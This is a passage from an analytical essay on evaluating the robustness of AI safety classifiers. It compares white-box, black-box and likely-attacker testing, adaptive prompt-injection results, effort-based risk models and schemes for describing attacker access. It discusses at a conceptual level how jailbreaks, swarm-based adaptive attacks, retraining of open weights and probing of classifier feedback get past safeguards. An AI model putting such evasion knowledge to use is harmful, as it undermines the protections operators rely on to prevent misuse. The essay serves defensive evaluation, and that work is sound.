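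Few people who attack a hosted service have close to the knowledge listed in this table. They usually lack the weights and may not know which classifiers are running, so a white-box figure might not describe any attacker the operator will face. It could also lead an operator to reject a classifier that would have stopped most real attempts. Williams-King and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of several of the studies above, said white-box access may have made the image problem "too difficult to solve". About 9,000 papers on that problem produced no satisfactory long-term defence, and a test that every defence fails is little help in choosing between them.

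Carlini and colleagues concede part of this in their guide. They say that a defence meant for security should have a threat model that fits some real adversary, and that a spam filter needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car when attackers can't access the filter's model.

The objection that attackers lack access to a model's parameters fails for published guard models, because anyone can download the weights. Attackers can also adapt to a hosted classifier without having its parameters. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine image-classifier defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength, to see whether defences that fail white-box tests might survive weaker attacks. Shi and colleagues assumed that attackers could see only Gemini's outputs or, at most, its output probabilities as well. They call both kinds of access realistic, and their adaptive attacks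 still succeeded often.

Telling testers how the defence works can also make up for their lack of time, because it lets them find sooner what outsiders might eventually discover. A test may last a few weeks, while attackers can work on a service for as long as it runs and share what they find. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system.

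Weights may be less useful to testers of language models than they were to testers of image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, note that human experts often devise the best attacks on language models, and that optimization with full access can't find these attacks. A white-box figure may therefore greatly understate the worst case. Rando and colleagues also note that companies change hosted systems without notice, so outside testers may not know which version they attacked. An informed test of a hosted service therefore needs the operator's cooperation.

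The objection is a good reason not to require white-box tests of every hosted classifier. But it does little to justify withholding the design from testers, because many employees know it and companies often describe it in public.

### Results that depend on the tester

Nearly all of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues got past had already undergone an adaptive test by their own developers. A reader who sees a test described as "adaptive" therefore knows that somebody tried to break the defence, but not how well they tried. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defence needs its own analysis. If so, a robustness figure partly measures the skill of the person who did the analysis.

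Google DeepMind has since measured how much a target's resistance depends on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used AI models as attackers and kept the target, the 100 test scenarios and the 150-query limit the same for each attacker. An attack succeeded if it made the target carry out an action unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted.

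| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

A team with only the three weaker attackers would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack. With the strongest attacker and a limit of 320 queries, its resistance fell to 66%. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers for these tests, so the figures are for the models alone, but a classifier's figure could depend on the attacker in the same way. A figure from an informed attacker stays valid if details of the defence leak, but it can go out of date when somebody builds a better attacker.

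Other teams can rarely check such figures. Kurakin and colleagues say that almost no adaptive attacker can be reproduced on new models, because most researchers withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. In early 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicted that few outsiders would retest language-model defences because of the expense. Nasr and colleagues did retest 12 defences later that year, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have far more computing power than most universities.

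A weak adaptive test can also make a defence look better than it is. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each action an AI agent proposes against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack against it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Either Progent is robust or the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues used a small model and a single hand-written attack template, and they say their result doesn't settle which explanation is right. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that adaptive attacks succeed more often than all others, but this one succeeded less often than the standard set.

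One reply is to automate part of the work so that every defence faces the same minimum test. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles attacks to suit a given defence. On 24 defences, it roughly matched or beat the leading standard tool, and for ten of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more inputs that fooled the model. This weakens the claim that adaptation can't be automated, though the comparison predates current language-model defences. Nasr and colleagues regard passing automated tests as necessary but insufficient, and warn developers against treating them as a target.

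A better reply is that a tester's lack of skill biases the measured attack success rate downward. The formula above takes the maximum over all allowed attacks, which a tester can miss but can't exceed. Apart from sampling error and mistakes in judging success, an adaptive test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. If a competent team gets past a classifier 60% of the time, a better team may do so more often, but the 60% result remains valid even if a worse team manages only 5%.

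This makes adaptive tests more useful for rejecting a classifier than for choosing between two. If one team reports a 10% attack success rate against one classifier and another team reports 30% against a second, the first classifier may be more robust, or the second may have faced better attackers. To find out which, the same attackers would have to put comparable effort into attacking both.

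## The case for testing against likely attackers and reporting their effort

An operator who learns that well-informed attackers get past a classifier 90% of the time still can't estimate the harm to expect without knowing how many people will try, what they know and how long they will persist. Supporters of testing against likely attackers want a robustness figure to help with this estimate. They argue that a test can mislead by assuming an attacker who is too strong as well as one who is too weak, because an operator who prepares for too strong an attacker may pay for protection against attacks that nobody makes.

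Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, warned that overestimating attackers gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real systems. Many published attacks assumed full access to the classifier, although most security companies keep their models private. An attacker might know the general design of a commercial malware detector but not its training data, and might know that it looks at system calls but not that it also uses a file's reputation. When Suciu and colleagues limited what the attacker knew and could change, an existing evasion attack became less effective. But their own attack, which corrupts a classifier's training data, still worked for a range of weaker attackers.

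### What real attackers seem to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for sophisticated attacks in the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these before they found 100 that might have been deliberate evasions. The rest were unlike the detector's training data. The 100 pages mostly used simple visual tricks, such as blurred or cropped logos, some of which phishers have used for decades.

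This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. The sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so the analysts would never have seen an attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. The researchers also can't be certain how attackers made a given page. In the slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

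*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese for the lack of evidence that real intruders use gradients, so it applies the argument to a new area but adds no new observations of attackers.

Attacks that take little effort may also do much less damage than those in worst-case tests. Apruzzese (2022) tested phishing detectors against 12 evasion attacks and found that the realistic ones reduced performance by 3% to 10%. The most realistic attacks had no effect on some detectors.

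Real attackers also usually face more than one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam in four layers. The company looks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally at the content of a post. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Sending many test posts in a short time is likely to trigger the first layer. A test that allows thousands of unrestricted queries to the content classifier therefore gives the attacker access that a spammer on Facebook doesn't have.

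### Counting effort

Malware studies often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues show why this can mislead, using a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Contestants could see the detectors' scores. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked equally successful teams by how few queries they had used.

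| Place | Queries | Known team size | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not stated | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Not stated | 42 |

Judged by queries, the winners were almost twice as efficient as the third-place contestant, but that contestant worked alone and finished 30 days earlier. The fourth-place team used by far the most queries but probably automated them and spent little human effort on each.

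Calendar days are not a reliable measure of effort either. The winners made their first submission on day 31 and said they had waited to see how others did. If both winners had worked for all 42 days, they would have put in seven times as many person-days as the third-place contestant, but nobody recorded how many hours anyone worked. Researchers who want to report effort have to log working time during the attack, because they can't work it out from the query count afterwards.

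Few researchers had reported attackers' effort. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 88 of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 covered attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

Apruzzese and colleagues propose that defenders start with the attacker's costs and benefits, which indicate how likely an attack is. Defenders can then combine that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and compare the risk with the price of a countermeasure. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably study attackers with perfect knowledge, but argue that companies have limited budgets and should deal with common attacks first. They also defend publishing defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since most companies are likely to face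 such attackers.

### Practical attacks and likely attackers

A test can use practical attacks without imitating a likely attacker. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, say that a practical threat model should allow only changes to the input with these properties:

- **Application-specific:** the changes suit the kind of input, since a method for altering images may be meaningless for programs.
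- **Semantics-preserving:** the altered input keeps its content or function, so altered malware still does its damage.
- **Automatable:** testers can repeat the attack on many inputs without much human work.
- **Fine-tunable:** testers can adjust the changes to search for blind spots that are hard to find.

The first two properties make a test more realistic because they exclude attacks that would fail outside the laboratory. The other two mainly help the tester, because a criminal may need only one file to get through and doesn't have to explore a classifier's blind spots. Demetrio and colleagues also apply their scheme to white-box attacks, so "practical" here doesn't mean that the attacker lacks access.

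Automating tests of AI safety classifiers can make them less realistic. Nasr and colleagues reported that skilled people still find attacks on language models that automated methods miss, so a fully automated test may leave out some of the attackers a service should worry about most.

### Testing the whole service

Red teams attack a system, on its owner's behalf or for research, to find its weaknesses. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that to test AI models realistically, red teams should start from the safety rules of a particular product and ask who would attack it, why, and with what resources. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, similarly object that researchers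 often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

Wang and colleagues say a realistic attacker on a hosted model should have a limited number of queries, because the operator can ban users and fix weaknesses. They also favour testing with attacks spread over a whole conversation, since defences trained against single messages often fail against such attacks.

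Proponents of testing against likely attackers argue that the usual white-box test is too weak for a model with published weights, because anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, and a small amount of retraining is generally enough to remove its safeguards. Similarly, someone who runs both an AI model and its guard model on their own computer can leave out the guard model instead of evading it. A white-box evasion rate for a published guard model therefore matters mainly when somebody else's service uses it.

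Wang and colleagues also want tests to cover how the service responds to misuse over time. An operator can review whole conversations and ban users who repeatedly make harmful requests. If a small group makes most of the harmful requests, bans can prevent much of the harm even when the classifier misses many individual prompts. This works only for harms that build up over many requests, because a single answer that is dangerous enough can do its damage before any review.

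The roadmap questions the use of percentages. A red team that makes one successful attempt and stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If it also makes 99 unsuccessful attempts, it will report 1%, although the model's weaknesses are the same. The time the team needed to find its successful attempt would be more useful to an operator than either percentage. The roadmap argues about priorities and has no experiments, so it doesn't show how much safer these additional measures make a service.

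### From evasion time to risk

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has helped to develop a method for estimating risk from red-team results. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes three steps: testing the safeguards, estimating the effort needed to evade them, and using that estimate to model how far the safeguards reduce misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example builds on a five-step evaluation process that AISI had already published.

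The developer first decides whom to worry about. In the example, this is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts on the threat then write a set of requests that represent the help such a person would want.

Red teamers try to get these requests answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red teamer's results form a curve relating time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

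Account bans would interrupt this test and make the results erratic, so the developer measures their effect separately. When red teamers do something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells them so and adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them to estimate *E(r)*, the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. This time delays the attacker's progress:

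$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here *Q* is the number of requests a person makes per week with an unprotected model, so *r/Q* is the time they would need for *r* requests. The function *p* gives the chance that an attempt of a given length succeeds, without safeguards ("pre") or with them ("post"). The equation means that the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The annual risk is then

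$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, and *f<sub>T</sub>* describes how long different attackers are willing to continue. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the AI model and again for a world with the protected model. The difference, called uplift, is the risk that the model adds.

An invented example shows how this differs from an attack success rate. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success if the attacker spends enough time on it and no chance otherwise. Using an unprotected model cuts the time needed from 30 weeks to 10, and evading a protected model's safeguards adds 15 weeks.

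| Invented example | Time needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 30 weeks | 5% | 0.1 |
| AI model without safeguards | 10 weeks | 40% | 0.8 |
| AI model with safeguards | 25 weeks | 10% | 0.2 |

The model adds 0.7 expected successes per year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. The safeguards remove six-sevenths of the added risk, even though a persistent attacker eventually gets every request answered. A worst-case test with no time limit would give an attack success rate of 100% for the same safeguards.

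For this method, Clymer and colleagues want red teamers who are more skilled on average than the novices they represent, are paid well for success, and have at least as much information about the safeguards as those novices would. An informed, adaptive test can therefore supply the evidence that supporters of realistic testing want, as long as the team records how much time it spends.

The step from time to risk is uncertain because nobody can observe directly how long would-be attackers are willing to continue, so the developer has to ask experts. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose cautious values throughout, but they warn that too much caution leads to false alarms and needless burdens on companies. The example also assumes that experts have ruled out serious risk from anyone except novices. A developer could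 learn little from it about the risk from a well-funded criminal group, or about a harm that takes only a few requests.

### The speed of repair

Attackers may find and share new methods after a service launches, which could quickly invalidate an estimate of attacker effort made before launch. Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco (2025) argue more generally, in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, that attackers can bypass every current detector under some conditions, and that developers should therefore put less effort into having the best detector on a particular day and more into adapting quickly.

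Cisco bases its approach on antivirus software, which companies update continually because they don't expect it to stop every new attack. When Cisco's analysts learn of a new attack on language models, they can write a signature for it in YARA, a pattern-matching tool originally made for identifying malware. A signature catches only inputs that fit its pattern, but Cisco can release it without retraining a classifier. Releasing a new classifier takes days or weeks. It might start blocking harmless prompts, so Cisco first runs it alongside the old one and compares the results, then moves customers over gradually.

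It matters how quickly an operator blocks new attacks. For example, if a new way past a classifier appears every 30 days and the operator blocks each one after 3 days, attackers have a working method 10% of the time. If the operator takes 15 days, they have one half the time. A score from a single day's test doesn't distinguish between these two services.

The argument needs response times and detection rates, but Swanda and colleagues report neither, saying instead that use by customers has validated their system. Quick fixes can also fail once attackers learn about them, as the signatures in Ponte and colleagues' malware detector mostly did. Fast repair gives lasting protection only if attackers take longer to find the next method than the operator takes to block it.

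### When attack skill gets cheaper

The main objection to relying on effort estimates is that AI may be shortening the time attackers need. If an AI model can do work that once took a skilled person weeks, an estimate in weeks of human effort soon becomes too high. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest AI attacker succeeded far more often than the weaker ones with the same number of queries, so a report that measured effort by the query limit would have shown no difference between them. Those tests measured the attackers' skill rather than the price of an attack, but they give little reason to expect an old effort estimate to stay accurate.

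The evidence about what real attackers do can become outdated in the same way. The phishers of July 2022 used simple tricks when those tricks still worked and more sophisticated attacks took more expertise. If defenders stop the simple tricks, or AI makes the sophisticated attacks just as easy, attackers have reason to switch. A classifier tested only against the old tricks would then look more robust than it is.

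Clymer and colleagues try to deal with this by testing continuously. Their hypothetical developer keeps a red team working after launch, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and lets testers use anything a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale. A new attack tool therefore affects the estimate as soon as the red team starts using it. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

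To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any request. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices still need time to carry out their plans. Both periods are illustrative, since the month is an arbitrary choice and the three months depend on example values for the attackers and the model. If AI also speeds up the rest of an attacker's work, the developer has less time to respond.

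Even with continuous testing, the risk calculation counts only the attacker's time. Someone who leaves an AI model searching for jailbreaks overnight spends money and uses computing power but needs almost none of their own time. The calculation also keeps the number of attempts per year fixed, and the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change it, although easier attacks might tempt more people to try. In the invented example above, a shared jailbreak that cut the evasion time from 15 weeks to one would reduce the total time needed to 11 weeks and remove most of the protection. If the number of attempts also doubled, the risk could exceed the original estimate for the model without safeguards.

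Better attackers can make any robustness figure out of date, but this is a bigger problem for effort estimates. The success rate in an adaptive test remains a lower bound on the worst case after new tools appear. But a red team that takes 15 weeks to succeed shows only that 15 weeks is enough. The safety case needs evidence that likely attackers can't succeed much faster, and each improvement in attack tools weakens that evidence. An effort estimate should therefore include the date of the test and a list of the AI tools the testers used.

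## The case for describing access in full instead of by two labels

Supporters of worst-case tests and of likely-attacker tests disagree about how much a test should assume the attacker knows, but both often describe that knowledge only as "white-box" or "black-box". Supporters of describing access in full object that each label covers attackers too different to compare.

Suciu and colleagues point to two studies that both describe a "black-box" attacker, although one attacker knew all the features (measurements of each input) that the classifier used and the other had only the raw inputs. The label also covers very different targets. Studies of image classifiers have reported black-box success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) reports that such attacks work less well against commercial cloud services, and attributes the gap to several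 common mistakes in the earlier research.

The label "white-box" is also imprecise. Ponte and colleagues tested two attackers with white-box access to the file classifier, and the signatures stopped far more attacks from the attacker who didn't know them.

Adding a middle label such as "gray-box" doesn't help much. Apruzzese and colleagues found inconsistent terminology in the security papers they reviewed. One paper's gray-box attacker knew almost everything about the model except its training data, whereas the gray-box attacker in Huang and colleagues' malware study didn't have the model at all.

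### Three sets of axes

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, proposed an early alternative to the two labels. They studied PDFrate, an online service that estimated the probability that a PDF file was malicious. They rated an attacker's knowledge as high or low for each of three components: the features, the training data, and the classification algorithm with its settings. This gives eight possible attackers. They tested the four with high knowledge of the features, because they knew of no technique for an attacker who lacked it.

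Access labeled "high" can still be incomplete. PDFrate used 202 features, but its developers had described only 135 of them. The attackers in the study could read those 135 and modify 68. One of PDFrate's training sets, about 10,000 files, was also public.

The best-informed attacker in this study fits neither common label. The attacker knew the algorithm, the training files and two thirds of the features, which was enough to train a close copy of the classifier, but did not have the real classifier's parameters. Whether this counts as white-box depends on whether the label requires having the parameters or only knowing how the classifier was built.

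The scheme also leaves out feedback. PDFrate returned a score for any file, but the attackers in the study prepared their files offline and submitted only the finished versions. The scheme would give the same rating to an attacker who used PDFrate's scores while preparing a file, even though that attacker would have had considerably more information.

Suciu and colleagues use four axes, whose initials give their model its name, FAIL:

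| Axis | What the tester has to settle |
|---|---|
| Features | Which features are secret, and can the attacker see their exact values? |
| Algorithm | Does the attacker know the type of classifier, how it was trained and its parameters? |
| Instances | How much of the training data does the attacker have, and is it enough to train a good substitute? |
| Leverage | Which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects? |

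The first three are close to Šrndić and Laskov's. Suciu and colleagues added leverage, which separates the 135 features that an attacker could read from the 68 that the attacker could modify. Researchers had often left it out. Of the nine published attacks that Suciu and colleagues checked against their model, six had no stated limits on what the attacker could change.

FAIL also applies its axes to defences to determine whether each one hides something from the attacker or limits what the attacker can do. It treats the number of queries as a budget to state separately, and has no axis for what the classifier returns.

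*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers, all called black-box in the literature, and sorts them on four axes. The first two cover feedback from the target, which is central to the scheme. One is whether the attacker can query the target before making the final attempt, and the other is what the attacker then sees: only the label the target chooses, the scores for a few leading categories, or the scores for every category. The remaining two axes describe the attacker's own data: how closely it resembles the target's training data, and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. The paper also notes whether the attacker has ready-made models to practise on.

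These axes give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them. That half includes all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that resembles the training data only partly or not at all. They think this kind of access may be the most relevant in practice, because attackers can collect a lot of roughly similar data but rarely get the private data behind a commercial classifier. A person attacking an AI safety classifier is probably in a similar position.

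Because the survey covers only image classifiers, some of its distinctions need adjusting for safety classifiers. An image service may have thousands of categories, so an attacker who sees all the scores learns more than one who sees a few. If a safety classifier only divides its probability between "safe" and "unsafe", an attacker who sees one score can work out the other.

### When equal access changes the ranking

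One attack can look better than another because its attacker was given more access. Suya and colleagues show this by rerunning a comparison from an earlier paper on image classifiers, in which the paper's own method, ODS-RGF, did better than an older one called Square Attack. ODS-RGF used four surrogate models, which are stand-ins for the target that the attacker can study freely, while Square Attack used none. Suya and colleagues added Hybrid-Square, a version of Square Attack that had the same four models.

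| Method | Uses the surrogate models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, the newer method needs about half as many queries as the older one. With equal access, the older method needs less than a tenth as many as the newer one and succeeds slightly more often. A defender who saw only the first two rows would overestimate the number of queries an attacker with surrogate models needs by a factor of ten.

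Computing time can have a similar effect. Suya and colleagues compared two methods that prepare inputs on surrogate models. One did slightly worse when both ran for the same number of rounds, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both ran for the same length of time.

The kind of feedback an attacker receives can also greatly affect the success rate. In the image studies, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to every score succeeded nearly always. In the malware study of payload size, hiding the scores made little difference. Either result may not hold for AI safety classifiers, so testers have good reason to state the feedback every time.

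An attack with better access can still do worse if it uses that access poorly. Suya and colleagues built an attack that used the score of the top category, and a label-only attack mostly beat it.

### Where the classifier runs

An attacker's access depends largely on where the operator runs the classifier. The antivirus company Kaspersky describes three arrangements in *How to confuse antimalware neural networks*.

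In the first, the detector is part of the program on the customer's computer. An attacker can install the program and extract the model from its code, which makes a white-box attack possible. Kaspersky cites outside researchers who reported doing this with a competitor's antivirus product.

In the second setup, the program on the customer's computer measures the file and sends the measurements to a model on the company's servers. The attacker can't extract the model but can work out which features it uses, and can get a label for any file by scanning it. Kaspersky calls this grey-box and says it is typical of the industry. In the third setup, the company receives the whole file and does everything on its own servers, so the attacker learns nothing about the features. Kaspersky considers this the hardest case for an attacker and didn't test it.

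Antivirus companies can't easily use the third arrangement for every file. Kaspersky mentions legal restrictions on collecting customers' files and the amount of data they would have to transfer. A hosted AI service doesn't face these obstacles, because it has to receive the user's whole prompt to answer it, so its operator can keep the entire classifier out of attackers' reach at little extra cost.

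A model kept on a server may not stay secret. Suya and colleagues discuss methods for building a working copy of a model from its answers to queries, although these can take many queries. One method needed at least four million for models trained on a small standard set of images. A query limit therefore affects how much an attacker can learn about the model, as well as how many attempts they get.

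### Three AI deployments

The same axes distinguish three common ways of running an AI safety classifier. In the first column below, a service uses a published guard model, and the attacker has correctly guessed which one.

| What the attacker has | Published guard model inside a service | Moderation service that returns scores | Classifier hidden in a chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Yes, unless the service has retrained the model | No | No |
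| Training data | Only if the developer published it | Usually not | Usually not |
| Feedback | Everything from a private copy, but only the visible response from the service | A score for each category of harm | A notice, a refusal, or no clear sign |
| Queries | Unlimited on the copy, limited on the service | Up to the provider's limit | Limited, and repeated attempts may cost the account |
| What the attacker can change | Any text on the copy | Any text sent for checking | The user's own messages and files, and the model's answers only indirectly |
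| Decision threshold | Unknown for the service | Can be estimated from the provider's own flag, but a customer may set another | Unknown |

Under the two common labels, the first column would be "white-box" and the other two "black-box". But those two have little in common except that the classifier's parameters are private, since a chat user may not even know that a classifier was involved.

Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when ordinary users may not be able to tell whether, when or why it acted, or what changed as a result. Some chat products are more visible than others. Claude's apps show the user clearly labelled notices. If another product only returns a refusal, the user can't tell whether a classifier stopped the request or the AI model declined it.

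One classifier can also give different people different feedback. A developer who uses a moderation service sees its scores, but visitors to the developer's site see only what the developer chooses to show them. A visitor who guesses which service the site uses can get the scores directly if they can open a developer account with that service. A tester who describes "the moderation service" as the target should therefore say which of these people the attacker represents.

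As the row on what the attacker can change shows, malware authors write the file that the detector examines, whereas a person attacking a classifier that checks an AI model's answers can influence those answers only through the model. Testers who send their own text straight to such a classifier therefore have more control over what it examines than a user of the finished product does, even if they know much less about the classifier's design.

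### What tests of AI safety classifiers leave unstated

None of the three schemes has an axis for the written policy that defines prohibited content. Malware researchers rarely need one, since people broadly agree that password-stealing programs are malicious. But an attacker who has read an AI safety classifier's policy knows which requests it allows and where its definitions are vague.

An attacker can have a classifier's weights without having its policy. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier, such as those in its moderation service, isn't given a written policy. It learns from examples that people have labelled under one, so the weights reflect the policy but don't contain its text. Since gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy as an input, an attacker can download the weights and still not know the policy a particular service gives it. "White-box" could describe a test with the service's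 policy, with a guess at it, or with a standard policy that no service uses.

The model also returns its reasoning with its conclusion. OpenAI intends the reasoning for developers, who can use it to see how the model reached a decision. If a service passed the reasoning on to its users, they would get more than a score and might learn which part of the policy their request violated. The most detailed level on Suya and colleagues' feedback axis is a full set of scores, so the axis would need another level for explanations.

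Testers may also leave out the other classifiers in the system. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content and then has its internal Safety Reasoner examine it. Content that the first stage misses never reaches the second. A tester with complete knowledge of only one stage might therefore learn little about the whole system.

The timing of a classifier's decision also affects the feedback an attacker gets. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background to avoid delaying the user, but can still intervene. An attacker might then see an answer before the classifier has finished, and think an attack succeeded when it was only detected late. A tester who stops watching at that moment would make the same mistake.

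Knowledge of a policy can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI says it often launches a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, which it can do faster than it could retrain a classifier. A test in the first week and another two months later could involve the same weights but different rules, and the attackers in the second test might know only the old rules. The tester should say which version of the policy the attackers had and which version they faced.

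An operator can report that the attackers had read the policy without publishing the policy. The same is true of thresholds and training data, so a full description of access needn't reveal anything the operator wants to keep secret.

### Whether long descriptions can be compared

One objection to describing access in full is that buyers need to compare classifiers. Two labels are crude, but buyers can at least use them to sort the results. If every developer describes a different attacker in eight or ten details, buyers may not be able to compare any of the figures.

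Deqiang Li, Qianmu Li and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, offer part of an answer. They describe an attacker's information about a malware detector with five numbers:

$$(a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4,a_5)$$

Five numbers describe the attacker's access. The first four represent how much the attacker knows about the training set, the type of defence, the features and the learning algorithm, and the fifth represents whether the attacker can query the detector without limit. The second and fifth are either 0 or 1, while the others range from 0 to 1. A completely black-box attacker is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a completely white-box attacker is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with many grey-box attackers in between.

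One attacker has at least as much access as another if none of its five numbers is lower. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked. For example, an attacker with a guard model's weights but not the service's policy can't be ranked against one with the policy and live scores but no weights. The label "white-box" would rank the first attacker higher without any evidence that weights are worth more than the policy.

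When attackers can be ranked by how much access they have, the ranking helps a buyer interpret the results. Suppose attackers who have scores and the written policy get 20% of prohibited requests past product A, while attackers who have only scores get 30% past product B. Product A did better even though its attackers had more access, so the difference in access can't explain its lead. If product A's attackers had seen only labels, their more limited access could explain it. In both cases the buyer still needs to know how skilled the attackers were, which requests they used and what the false positive rates were.

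Adding the five numbers into a single access score would bring back the problem with the labels. Deqiang Li and colleagues measure knowledge of features as the share that the attacker knows, so knowing 135 of PDFrate's 202 features gives about 0.67. This treats every feature as equally useful. Adding that score to the one for training data would also assume that a tenth of the features is as useful to an attacker as a tenth of the training files. They conclude in their survey that knowledge of the features is critical to an attacker's success, which suggests that the five numbers shouldn't be weighted equally.

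The objection does become stronger as the description gets longer. Suppose that each of *n* axes is simply yes or no, and that two attackers get their values at random. The chance that they can be ranked, counting identical attackers as ranked, is

$$2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Two attackers can be ranked if one has at least as much access as the other on every axis. If each axis has two equally likely levels and the axes are independent, about 72% of attacker pairs can be ranked with three axes, 44% with five and 20% with eight. Real attackers would be easier to rank, because access on one axis tends to come with access on others. For instance, someone with the weights can also get scores from a private copy. Still, a longer description will leave more pairs of results that can't be ranked.

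A buyer is better off knowing that two results can't be ranked than relying on a shared label that hides why they can't be. But knowing this doesn't help the buyer choose between products. To allow that choice, testers need to agree on a few attackers in advance and test every product against them, as the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition did. Suya and colleagues likewise advise researchers to compare attacks only under the same access conditions.

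For AI safety classifiers, the agreed attackers could follow the three deployments above. One would have the weights, one would have scores, and one would see only what a chat user sees. Testing each with and without the written policy makes six tests per product, which a large developer can run but a small one may not be able to. A developer who can run only one test should choose the attacker who matches how customers will use the classifier, and describe that attacker in full so that others can repeat the test on a competing product.

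## Whether a result holds for another attacker or a deployed system

An operator who wants to know how well a classifier will hold up against a particular attacker often has only a published test run under different conditions. The test may have given the attacker more information, targeted another classifier of similar design, or covered only one of the service's components. How much the operator can infer depends on what differs between the test and the service.

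### From a stronger attacker to a weaker one

Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but not the reverse. Extra knowledge only adds options. If *A*<sub>less</sub> is the set of attacks open to an attacker with less knowledge and *A*<sub>more</sub> the set open to one with more, everything in the first set is also in the second, so

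$$\max_{a\in A_{\text{less}}} s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A_{\text{more}}} s(a)$$

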